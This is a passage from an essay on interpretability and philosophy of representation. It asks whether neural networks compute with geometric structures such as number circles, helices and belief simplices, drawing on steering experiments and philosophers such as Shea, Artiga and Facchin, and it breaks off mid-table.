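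Rotation doesn't need every distance to be right. As with the hue circle, a network could stretch the circle into an ellipse if later weights undid the stretch. Consecutive days don't even have to be close together. Suppose Monday were at zero and each day were three-sevenths of a turn after the previous one, so that Tuesday's neighbours on the circle were Thursday and Sunday. Friday would be at five-sevenths of a turn, and adding four days would add another five-sevenths, ending three-sevenths past a full turn, which is still Tuesday. But rotation would fail if Tuesday and Wednesday swapped places on the original circle, because one day after Monday would come out as Wednesday.

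The method therefore depends on addition, with adding days corresponding to adding angles. This correspondence is a homomorphism, so it fits O'Brien and Opie's definition of structural resemblance. It fits less well with Churchland's idea that distance represents how similar two things are.

### Small networks trained only to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition and found that the networks used trigonometry to add. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, describes a one-layer network that added numbers on a cycle of 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network represented each number by cosines and sines and combined them using trigonometric identities.

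With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998. Networks widen the gap between these scores by using several circles with different step sizes, or frequencies. On a circle where each number is 40 places further round than the last, the neighbouring answers score −0.61. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda's networks used between three and eight frequencies.

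Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by following the calculation through the weights and activations and by ablating particular frequencies. They also found that the networks first memorised their training sums, then gradually built the circular mechanism, and finally lost the memorised answers. The networks suddenly became good at new sums only late in this process. Separable patterns had already appeared with memorisation, so the circles, rather than separability, explain the later success.

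This is the clearest case of a network using its arrangement to compute, although the networks only did addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses the same use of circles in two-layer fully connected networks, which are more similar to the colour networks.

Finding a circle in a network's activations doesn't reveal exactly how the network adds. Zhong and colleagues, who named the rotation method the Clock, found in 2023 that some networks used another method, which they called the Pizza. It averages the points for a and b. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, at (a + b)/2, or directly opposite, and later units can compute the sum from that. Changing the training settings could change which method a network learned. Both methods depend on the circle, so the network uses the arrangement in either case.

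### Numbers on a helix

Large language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three of these models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the hidden pattern for a number a as a mixture of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix because an ordinary helix combines a straight line with one circle, and this pattern combines a line with four.

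The circle with a period of 10 tracks the last digit. For 27 + 35, the position on this circle moves seven-tenths of a turn and then another five-tenths, ending two-tenths past a full turn, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with a period of 100, the position moves 0.27 of a turn and then another 0.35, ending at 0.62, which gives the approximate answer. The period-2 circle has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

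Researchers tested whether GPT-J used the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the pattern for that number with one for the right number, rebuilt from the nine quantities. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. For comparison, they also tried replacing it with the complete pattern, the complete pattern's nine most variable dimensions, the circles without the straight line, and a polynomial in the number. The figures are for the layer where each replacement had its largest effect.

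| Pattern patched in | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 | a ÷ 5, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
| Nine most variable dimensions | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| Circles only | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 | 4.25 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix did nearly as well as the complete pattern and more than twice as well as the polynomial. For multiplication and division it had little or no advantage over the polynomial, so the models probably use something else as well. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, it had no causal relevance, which shows that the order of the numbers matters and that nine flexible quantities aren't enough by themselves. Removing the helix from the patterns hurt addition about as much as removing the patterns altogether.

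Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, copied the two helices to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then built a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turned it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that it uses the identities for cos(a + b) and sin(a + b), and acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the model uses.

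*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) offers a rival account, in which language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", made up of many units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result in a certain range. The two accounts overlap. For example, a unit that is active for even sums follows a simple rule and also contributes to the circle with a period of 2.

### Calendar circles that identify but don't add

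Large models also have circles for days and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found them in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and tested the models on questions such as "What month is four months from January?"

| Model | Days, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
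| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, so a model can have both circles and be unable to calculate with them.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues located the plane of the circle in the pattern for the starting day or month. Within that plane, they moved the pattern to the point for a different day or month, and they replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer did, so two dimensions were enough to specify where the model starts counting.

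They also moved the pattern to positions that don't correspond to any day, trying 100 angles at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. In Mistral, the top answer depended mostly on the angle. A rotation mechanism would produce this result, but so would dividing the plane into seven wedges, one for each day, and then looking up the answer in a memorised table.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative test of whether a model adds months by rotating a 12-month circle. On that circle, 3 and 15 are both March, so a model that added this way would lose the total once it passed December. The researchers took the pattern Llama 3.1 8B produced for "six months after August" at layer 18, where it combined the month and the number. When they patched the relevant part of that pattern into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 (6 + 8)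 and never answered February. It also gave different numbers for totals of 3 and 15.

These patches produced the predicted total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The reverse patch also worked, with activity from "6 + 8 =" making the model answer "February" to a question about months. For month questions that the model normally got wrong, such as twenty months after October, 63% of patches showed that it had reached the correct total, 30 in this example, but failed to convert it into a month.

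The month circle was visible throughout at the word for the starting month. At the end of the prompt, no circle for the answer appeared until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18. The network therefore seems not to have used the circle for the addition itself. This doesn't contradict Engels and colleagues, who mainly showed that the circle identifies the starting day or month. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a compatible result. In tasks with days, months and clock times, changing the starting value had larger effects in early layers, while changing the answer had larger effects in late ones.

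The network used other circles to do the addition. Feucht and colleagues fitted circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 to ordinary sums, then used them to steer the answers to the calendar questions. For "four months after March", where the total is 7, setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers generally shifted as predicted across targets. However, the researchers had to make the new values ten times as large as the natural ones, which suggests that these circles weren't the only influence on the answer.

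The same experiments give the single-unit view some of its best evidence. Removing just 28 units, about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of layer 18, lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other units there lowered it only to 86%. Each of the 28 belonged to a group with its own period. One responded when the total was odd, and removing it together with its counterpart for even totals shifted some of the probability to answers one too high or too low. But most units could not give the answer alone. For 18 + 4, only the combined output of the units with a period of 5 pointed to the right place on the circle for that period.

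### How word counts can make a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the month circle to how often words occur together, which would explain why models have it even if they don't use it to add. In ordinary text, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how many months apart they are. The researchers prove that this regularity is enough to make simple word-embedding models, which turn words into lists of numbers, arrange the months in a circle.

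Four seasons show why. Suppose each season's name occurs near itself three times, near each neighbouring season twice and near the opposite season once.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying this table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) doubles the list, giving (2, 0, −2, 0). The same happens with (0, 1, 0, −1). Apart from the overall average, these two lists account for everything in the table. A model that summarises the table efficiently will therefore give each season one number from each list: spring (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0) and winter (0, −1). These four points lie in order round a circle, even though they come only from word counts. For 12 months, the lists are cosines and sines.

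The circle also survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, which also affects which other words appear near each month. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries and, for musical chords, predicts the circle of fifths from music theory.

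The circle would appear even in a model that never had to calculate a date, so its resemblance to the calendar is weaker evidence that a model uses it to calculate dates. Still, an inherited structure can be useful, and later layers may depend on it in some tasks but not others.

### Steering along a curve

If a network depends on a curved structure, then moving a pattern along the curve should produce more sensible outputs than moving it in a straight line. On the seven-day circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 of a radius from the centre. Every day's score there is between −0.22 and 0.20, so no day stands out. Halfway along the curve, Tuesday and Wednesday both score 0.90.

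In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B. For questions about days, months, letters and ages, they averaged the layer-28 patterns for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the model's normal output probabilities. For days, this curve was also a loop, because the model gave most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours.

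They then moved the activation pattern from one answer to another in 50 steps. At each step they measured how far the output was from the curve of normal outputs, using −log(Σ√(pi·qi)), which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q are identical. The table shows the average of this distance along the path (lower is better) and the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

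| Task | Output error, curved path | Output error, straight path | Correlation, curved distances | Correlation, straight distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The straight line's error was, on average, about 2.8 times as large as the curve's. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activation patterns that would produce a smooth series of outputs, and these patterns followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did.

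The effect is clear, but we can learn little from it about how the model adds. These patterns are at layer 28, the fourth from last, and represent the answer. The addition happens ten layers earlier, at layer 18. This close to the output, the patterns may be similar only because they lead to similar outputs.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the steering at layer 2, so that most of the network still had to process the altered pattern. The output no longer changed smoothly. As the pattern moved round the ring at constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28, and found seven regions where the effect was weak, one around each day. These regions extended inward and outward from the ring like spokes. The same structure appeared in Mistral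 7B and, less consistently, in GPT-2 XL.

They then looked for something the gaps between the days might represent. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" shifts the pattern slightly towards Monday, and "very late" shifts it towards Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but clock times moved the pattern by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering the pattern halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

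When a sentence was evenly split between two days, the pattern moved inward along the line from the center to one day, with a radius 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence was definite. So uncertainty didn't produce patterns in the gaps between days either. In natural text, the words before the name of a day mostly shifted all seven days' patterns together.

These results favour the view that the days occupy separate regions, at least in early layers. The days lie in order around the circle, but the network doesn't use the circle as a continuous scale. This interpretation is tentative because scores for the names of days accounted for a good part of the sensitivity pattern, and low sensitivity isn't a proven sign of a discrete state. Days are also discrete in ordinary use, so a model has little reason to represent the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday.

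The structuralist view is more plausible for continuous quantities. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model inferred the bell curve that a series of numbers came from. Researchers then steered its activations from those for a curve centred on 300 towards those for one centred on 700, each with a standard deviation of 100. Moving the activations in a straight line produced a prediction centred on 500 but much too wide, similar to an equal mixture of the two original curves, which would have a standard deviation of about 224. Moving them along the curved path through intermediate cases kept the standard deviation close to 100, so positions along that path did correspond to intermediate beliefs.

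Wurgaft and colleagues had similar success with a small video model that predicts the movement of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight path blurred the car and then made it jump. They calculated this model's probabilities for the car's position from the distances between activation patterns, so the match between activations and probabilities was partly guaranteed by the method, and the predicted pictures are better evidence.

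They also gave Llama a long random walk among arbitrary words on an invented 5-by-5 grid. The hidden patterns formed a curved sheet that matched the grid, and steering along one direction of the sheet changed either the predicted row or the predicted column, with little effect on the other. Ordinary word statistics can't explain this sheet, because the words had no such relations before the prompt. *Context Is King* (2026), which also used patching, found that when a prompt specifies relations that conflict with those learned in training, the structure from the prompt affects the answer, rather than the structure from training.

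### Beliefs and character counts

Some arrangements represent a network's predictions rather than its past inputs. Suppose a machine has three hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. An observer who knows how the machine works can't see its state, but can assign a probability to each of the three states. The probabilities add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners and equal probabilities in the middle. The observer updates the probabilities after each new symbol, which moves the point.

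For some machines that emit symbols, the set of beliefs an ideal observer can reach is a fractal too intricate to match by luck. Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the symbols from such machines, and reported in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) that a flat projection of the final hidden activations closely reproduced the predicted fractal. This is stronger evidence of resemblance than a ring of five hues, but it shows only that an observer can read the beliefs from the activations, not that the network uses them.

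*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) adds an intervention on the language model Qwen3.5-9B. The model read a series of symbols from a hidden-state machine, and the experiment replaced the belief in the model's hidden patterns with another one. The model's predictions then usually matched the new belief better than the belief implied by the symbols. Replacing the belief with a random one produced no such shift. A partition of the triangle into a few regions wouldn't predict the shift, because the measure compares the probabilities of all the symbols, not just which one is most likely.

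The same thing is harder to show for beliefs about ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model for triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives, then steered along eight promising candidates. All eight had positive steering scores, but most overlapped with the scores of comparison groups that weren't expected to have any such structure. Using the pattern's position inside the shape also improved text prediction for only one candidate.

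In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives words and pieces of words, not letters, so it has to add up their lengths. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far in a line along a curve in a few dimensions of activation space, and that attention heads "twist" this curve to compare the count with the line width.

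Twisting works because an attention head compares patterns by multiplying their corresponding values and adding the products, and the result is largest when the patterns point the same way. Suppose for simplicity that the current count and the line width lie on the same arc, at 3 degrees per character. If a head twists the count forward by 15 degrees, the match is best when the line has five characters left. Several heads that twist by different amounts can together measure how much room remains.

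The model then compares the remaining room with the length of the next word. It represents the two in roughly perpendicular directions, so that a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The model therefore uses the curve to measure and a separable region to decide, which suggests that the two views can describe different stages of one computation. Gurnee and colleagues supported this account by intervening on the activations, and also found strings of characters that disrupt the count. Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers have to look for the mechanism in other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it breaks lines.

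### Planes, curves and backup mechanisms

A sceptic can accept the results of most of these interventions and still say that the curves are unnecessary, because a circle lies in a plane and two ordinary linear features, a cosine and a sine, describe it completely. Engels and colleagues answer that the two features aren't independent, since the cosine leaves only two possible values for the sine. They acknowledge that their definition is statistical and doesn't establish how the network uses the features.

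Comparing steering along curved and straight paths is a flawed test of whether networks use the arrangement. A curve fitted through real activation patterns stays close to them, while a straight line may not, so steering along the curve could work better simply because the network handles familiar patterns better. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which steers by a learned geometry, does not claim that a smooth surface exists in the model, because its data are finite and clustered. Tests that break the order, such as the shuffled helix, or distinguish competing algorithms, such as the totals of 3 and 15, are more informative.

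*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) separates four claims that people conflate when they say that a model represents numbers on a curve: a set of directions carries the information, the activations form a curve within the space those directions span, the curve belongs to the named concept and not to a related one, and the curve affects the output. Reading the number from the activations establishes only the first. The study tested all four claims on arithmetic in three families of models, and some shapes failed because moving along them had too little effect on the answer.

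Passing all four tests would still not show that the network needs the shape, because it might have another way of reaching the answer. Testing that requires removing the shape and anything else that could do the same job. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar circular patterns for numbers can differ fundamentally in how those patterns function. Among the large models, the evidence that the shape is needed is best for addition, where removing the helix did nearly as much harm as removing the whole pattern. But Llama 3.1 8B still got 24% of its sums right without the 28 units that did most of the adding at layer 18.

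## Does resemblance explain anything beyond cause and correlation?

When a network adds two numbers by rotation, the circular arrangement of its activations matches the task and affects the answer, but the match may not explain why the answer is right. In the colour network, red surfaces cause hidden-layer patterns in one region of activation space, so those patterns correlate with red, and they switch on the output unit for red. This account uses only causes and correlations, one colour at a time. If it is complete, the patterns may well resemble the hue circle, but the resemblance adds nothing to the explanation.

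### Resemblance as a cause of success

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in *Structural Representations* (2017) that resemblance is itself a cause of success and comes in degrees. Suppose a hiker uses a map to choose the shorter of two routes, which are 6 and 8 kilometres long, and the map gets each length wrong. If the errors are random with a standard deviation of 10% of the true length, she picks the longer route about 2% of the time. With errors of 25% she picks it about 21% of the time, and with errors of 50% about 34%. On an interventionist view of causation, a factor is a cause if changing it would change the outcome, so how well the map resembles the ground is a cause of her success.

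Gładziejewski had already proposed four conditions for something inside a system to be a structural representation of a target. Facchin (2023), in *Neural representations unobserved*, treats them as the standard account:

- It is structurally similar to the target.
- The similarity lets it guide the system's actions towards the target.
- It can do so even when the target isn't acting on it, as a map of Tokyo can help someone in Buenos Aires plan a trip.
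- The system can detect when it is wrong.

Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) covers collections of states. Let V be a relation among the states, let H be a relation among things in the world, and let f assign a thing to each state. There is a structural correspondence if, for every pair of states,

V(vi, vj) if and only if H(f(vi), f(vj))

O'Brien and Opie's definition is weaker, because it covers only some of the states and requires the implication in only one direction. Shea also holds that a correspondence matters only if the system exploits it. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, restates this as three conditions:

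1. The correspondence holds.
2. Some component of the system is sensitive to V, so that V makes a difference to what happens next.
3. Together, these two facts explain how the system uses the states and their relation to perform its task.

The favourite example is the rat's hippocampus, where each "place cell" fires most when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, although they need not be close together in the brain. Before a run, the cells for places along a route can fire in the order the rat will pass those places. Shea supposes that rats choose the shortest route by choosing the shortest firing sequence. If so, a relation among cells represents a relation among places, and something in the brain responds to the relation among cells.

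Shea, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski all suggest much the same test for exploitation, which is to vary how closely the two relations match while keeping what each state corresponds to fixed. If success rises and falls with the match, that is some evidence that the system uses the match. Artiga thinks that Churchland and others who explain neural networks by resemblance still have to show that the networks pass this test.

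### What the colour network's output layer responds to

An output unit in the colour network responds to where the current pattern lies relative to the unit's weights, not to how far that pattern is from the patterns for other cards.

In a simplified version, the five hues are evenly spaced around a ring of radius 1. Each output unit's weights point at its own hue, so its score is the cosine of the angle between that hue and the current pattern. Noise then pushes the pattern for a red card 20 degrees towards the next hue. The table compares a ring in the true hue order with a shuffled ring on which no hue is next to its real neighbours. In both cases the output weights match the positions of the hues.

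| Position on the ring | Score | Hue in the true order | Hue in the shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.94 | Red | Red |
| 72° | 0.62 | Yellow | Green |
| 144° | −0.56 | Green | Purple |
| 216° | −0.96 | Blue | Yellow |
| 288° | −0.03 | Purple | Blue |

The answer is red on both rings. A push of more than 36 degrees would change it to whichever hue is next on that ring. If this happens to one card in ten, both networks name 90% of the cards correctly. Shuffling the ring therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, even though it changes the correlation between the ring's distances and those on the true hue circle from 1 to −1.

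However, the mistakes differ in size. With the true order, a wrong answer is one step away on the hue circle, and with the shuffled order it is two, so the average error doubles from 0.1 steps to 0.2. This matters if success means getting as close as possible, as it might when matching paint. But the colour network's training doesn't reward closeness, at least if it penalises every wrong answer equally.

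The test therefore gives different results depending on what counts as success. To name the hue, the output layer uses only the boundaries. The similarity of hues affects which unit scores second highest and which mistakes are likely. A later system that read all five scores could use that information, but the network as designed has no such system.

### Several correspondences at once

In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) try to explain in more detail how a system could exploit structural similarity. Their Correspondence Network Framework starts from classifications, a mathematical idea that Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman published in 1997. A classification consists of particular things (tokens), types, and a record of which tokens belong to which types. For example, one classification could sort colour cards by hue, and another could sort hidden patterns by region.

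An infomorphism links two classifications through a pair of functions. Here one function assigns a hue to each region, and the other assigns to each card the hidden pattern it produces. The two functions form an infomorphism if, for every card b and region a,

the pattern for b lies in a if and only if b has the hue assigned to a

The condition is that a card is red exactly when its pattern is in the red region. Any network that sorts all its cards correctly meets this condition, whatever the distances between its regions, and both rings in the table would meet it without noise. To describe hue similarity, we would have to treat pairs of cards as tokens and "close together" as a type. The formalism allows this, but it doesn't treat relations among hues as special.

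Real systems rarely match this exactly, so Mamak and Miłkowski relax the condition. In an infocorrespondence, things can belong to types to a degree, and the equivalence need hold for only some tokens and some types. This condition alone is very easy to meet, so the framework depends much more on what a system does with its correspondences.

Mamak and Miłkowski point out that the same neural activity can take part in several classifications at once, perhaps by shape in one processing stream and by motion in another. A system that compares these classifications can detect when they conflict, which gives it some access to its own errors. They treat this check as essential to representation. They doubt that a frog's bug detector represents anything, because frogs don't seem to register a conflict after swallowing a dummy. They keep Gładziejewski's other conditions but drop the requirement that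 a representation must work without its target, at least in its strong form.

The colour network fails their standard because, once training is over, it doesn't check its answers against anything. We could add a second network that sees the same surface under a different lamp, and a unit that signals when the two disagree. If the unit signalled every disagreement equally, hue similarity would still make no difference to its output. But if it signalled for "red" against "green" and not for "red" against "purple", it would be responding to a relation that matches the hue circle, and scrambling that relation would make it signal the wrong disagreements.

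The framework is partly a reply to the philosopher Matej Kohar, who argued in 2023 that a vehicle's structure already determines its structural similarity to a target. If so, we can explain success by the vehicle's structure alone, without its content. Mamak and Miłkowski answer that similarity is a relation between two things, so one of them alone can't determine it. They are right, because if people began to judge hues differently, the colour network's match with human judgement would change even if its weights stayed the same. But the reply shows only that correctness depends on the world as well as on the network, which is also true of a card-by-card correspondence between patterns and hues.

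### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. A relation can be any list of pairs, so given enough objects, we can always find a relation among them with whatever structure we like. Learning that some such relation exists therefore teaches us only how many objects there are.

Resemblance has the same problem. If green and purple have swapped places on a ring, we can still call two patterns "linked" when they belong to red and yellow, yellow and green, green and blue, blue and purple, or purple and red. The links among the patterns then match the hue circle perfectly. Fixing in advance which pattern goes with which card ruled out some accidental matches earlier, but it doesn't help here because we are still free to choose the relation.

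Even natural relations can give odd results. On the shuffled ring in the table, patterns are farther apart exactly when their hues are more alike, and O'Brien and Opie's definition would count this correspondence as a resemblance.

The standard reply is to count only relations to which the system is sensitive. Facchin, a critic of structural representations, accepts this restriction. He notes that unnatural mappings always exist, but finds it very doubtful that brains are sensitive to them. Nothing in the colour network responds to the list of "linked" pairs, so that match doesn't count.

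This reply makes resemblance a substantive claim again, but it raises a problem for the colour network. The network's output units are sensitive to how far a pattern lies from each of five boundaries, but not to how far the red patterns lie from the purple ones. If only exploited relations count, the match between hidden distances and the hue circle fails for almost the same reason as the list does, although the match is far more natural than the list.

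### A row of detectors

O'Brien and Opie use a mercury thermometer to illustrate second-order resemblance, while Facchin uses it as an example of an indicator, something whose state simply signals a condition in the world. Alex Morgan argued in *Representations Gone Mental* (2014) that detectors are structural representations, and Nirshberg and Shapiro concluded in *Structural and Indicator Representations* (2021) that the two differ only in degree. If they are right, explaining something by resemblance may be no different from explaining it by correlation.

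The hue circle itself can come from a row of detectors. Suppose that a hidden layer has five units, one for each hue. If each unit is fully active for its own hue and silent for the rest, red produces (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and every pair of hues is 1.41 apart. Now broaden the units so that each is also half active for its two neighbours:

| Hue | Red unit | Yellow unit | Green unit | Blue unit | Purple unit |
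|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yellow | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Purple | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Neighbouring hues are now 1 apart and all other pairs are 1.58 apart, so the distance correlation with the hue circle is 1. The only change is that the detectors became less selective. An output layer that ignored any activity below 0.75 would name the hues as before.

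Artiga agrees that detectors have structure but denies that they always use it. His example is a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a hunting bat's ultrasound arrives. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when on as when off, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of the usual background noise. The ratio between the firing rates then corresponds to the ratio between the frequencies. But if a drug changed the firing ratio to 100 while the cell still switched on for the same sounds, the cricket would escape just as often, because it uses only the cell's two states and not the relation between them.

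Artiga extends this to detectors with many levels, such as a photoreceptor whose firing rate varies with the light. We could list each firing rate with the light level that produces it and the effect it has on later cells. This list would explain what the receptor contributes without comparing one rate with another. The receptor would contribute the same even if we scrambled the rates, provided that each still matched one light level and had the right effect.

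This is convincing for a system that already works, but less so for one that is still learning. If similar light levels produce similar firing rates, a later cell that has learned the right response to two levels will probably respond sensibly to a level in between. If the firing rates were scrambled, the cell would have to learn the response to each level separately. The order may help explain how the cell learned the right responses, even if it makes no use of the order afterward.

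Facchin describes an experiment that fits this pattern. Hartmann and colleagues (2016) gave rats a cap of infrared sensors that fed into the brain's map of the body surface. For some rats the wiring matched the map's layout, so that the front sensor went to the area for the head, and for others it didn't. All the rats eventually learned to find infrared lights about equally well, but those with orderly wiring learned faster. Facchin takes this as evidence that the layout doesn't guide action, and doubts that faster learning should count. He also points out that the experiment changed both the layout and which sensors the neurons received input from.

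### Whether the patterns do a representation's job

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey turned his earlier doubts about networks into a general demand, which philosophers call the job description challenge. Anyone who explains behaviour by internal representations has to say what those states do that makes them representations and not just causes. If red surfaces switch on a state, and that state switches on the answer "red", it works like a relay, and calling it a representation seems to add little. By 2007 Ramsey thought that structures a system uses like maps could meet the demand.

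In *The physics of representation*, the neuroscientist Poldrack (2020) argues that the states of brains and artificial networks meet this condition too. He concedes that reliable causation isn't enough for representation. Cells in the pancreas respond electrically to blood sugar much as neurons respond to stimuli, but few philosophers would say that the cells represent it. He thinks visual networks differ because their activity reflects the structure of the visual world.

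His main argument is that intelligent behaviour would be impossible without such structure, because a system would have to memorise the right response to every input. Two pixels with 256 levels of grey each have 65,536 possible combinations. A photograph of Poldrack's cat has about 1.5 million pixels, so there are far more possible pictures of that size than atoms in the universe. Networks with only tens of millions of adjustable numbers can still recognise new photographs of cats because their design and training match regularities in the world, such as the fact that a cat remains a cat when it moves slightly to the left.

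The colour network is a small example of this. Even if each of its 61 inputs had only ten levels, there would be 10^61 possible spectra, but the network has only 206 weights and biases. It must therefore treat many different spectra alike, and it can name the colours of new cards only if the spectra it treats alike tend to have the same colour.

That match between network and world is real, but it isn't yet the one O'Brien and Opie need, because tight, well-separated clusters would be enough to produce it. Networks that have undergone neural collapse are also insensitive to irrelevant differences between photographs, and they generalise well even though their categories are all equally far apart. Poldrack's argument is a better defence of structure within and around categories than of the distances between them.

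Poldrack also applies two traditional tests. One is that a representation should be able to work when its target is absent. He cites a 2019 experiment in which researchers stimulated a mouse's visual cortex with light and the animal behaved as if it had seen something. To the objection that outside stimulation isn't true decoupling, he replies that it fits a published definition. We could similarly set the colour network's hidden units to a typical red pattern with no card present, and it would output "red". But pushing a thermostat's switch by hand also turns on the heating, so a forced response doesn't distinguish representations from detectors.

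The other test is whether the system can be wrong. A tiny change to a photograph of a panda can make a network label it a gibbon. Poldrack argues that this is an error rather than a sign that the label means "gibbon or doctored panda", because we know the network was trained to classify objects correctly. By the same reasoning, a red card in the green region is an error. This is a useful answer to the disjunction problem, but its standard of correctness comes from the training objective, not from resemblance.

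### Facchin's search for the vehicle

Many philosophers who favour structural representations also think that explanations in neuroscience should describe mechanisms, which consist of real parts acting on one another. Facchin argues that this commits them to finding structural representations among the parts of the brain, and that nobody has found any.

Facchin's argument about activation spaces applies directly to hidden layers. A paper map shows all its towns at once, but the colour network's three hidden units can't hold the red and purple patterns at the same time, so those patterns can't be parts of one larger object that resembles the hue circle. The activation space is a set of possible states, which is an abstraction and so can't be a working part of a machine. O'Brien and Opie had themselves noticed that the patterns don't occur together, but for Facchin this rules out the whole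 proposal. He also rejects connection weights, although they are all present together, because each weight usually contributes to many contents and each content depends on many weights.

Shea's definition seems to avoid this, since it allows a structural representation to be a collection of separate representations. Facchin replies that a dot on a map stands for a town only because the whole map stands for the region. If the parts represent things only because the whole does, the whole has to exist.

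Facchin leaves open the possibility that the similarity between an activation space and its domain might determine what each pattern means, even though the space is not itself a representation. O'Brien and Opie could accept this and keep much of their theory of content. They would find it harder to keep the claim that resemblance powers the computation, because a comparison with patterns that aren't currently active can't cause anything.

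He concludes that without structural representations, his opponents must give up either mechanistic explanation or representational explanation. He doesn't conclude that the brain contains no representations of any kind. His argument also relies on a strict definition of representation. Someone who only wants to know why the colour network succeeds doesn't need to care whether its activation space is an object.

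### Artiga's five readings

Artiga argues that "using a structural correspondence" can mean at least five things, and that none of them supports the idea that structural representations are a distinctive and especially clear kind of representation. Each reading in the table adds a requirement to the ones above it.

| Requirement | Mechanism that meets it | Does the colour network meet it for hue similarity? |
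|---|---|---|
| The correspondence explains how the system uses its individual states | The cricket's bat detector | Yes, in this loose sense |
| The system also uses relations among the states | Bees learning which colours go with nectar | Only if near misses count as partial success |
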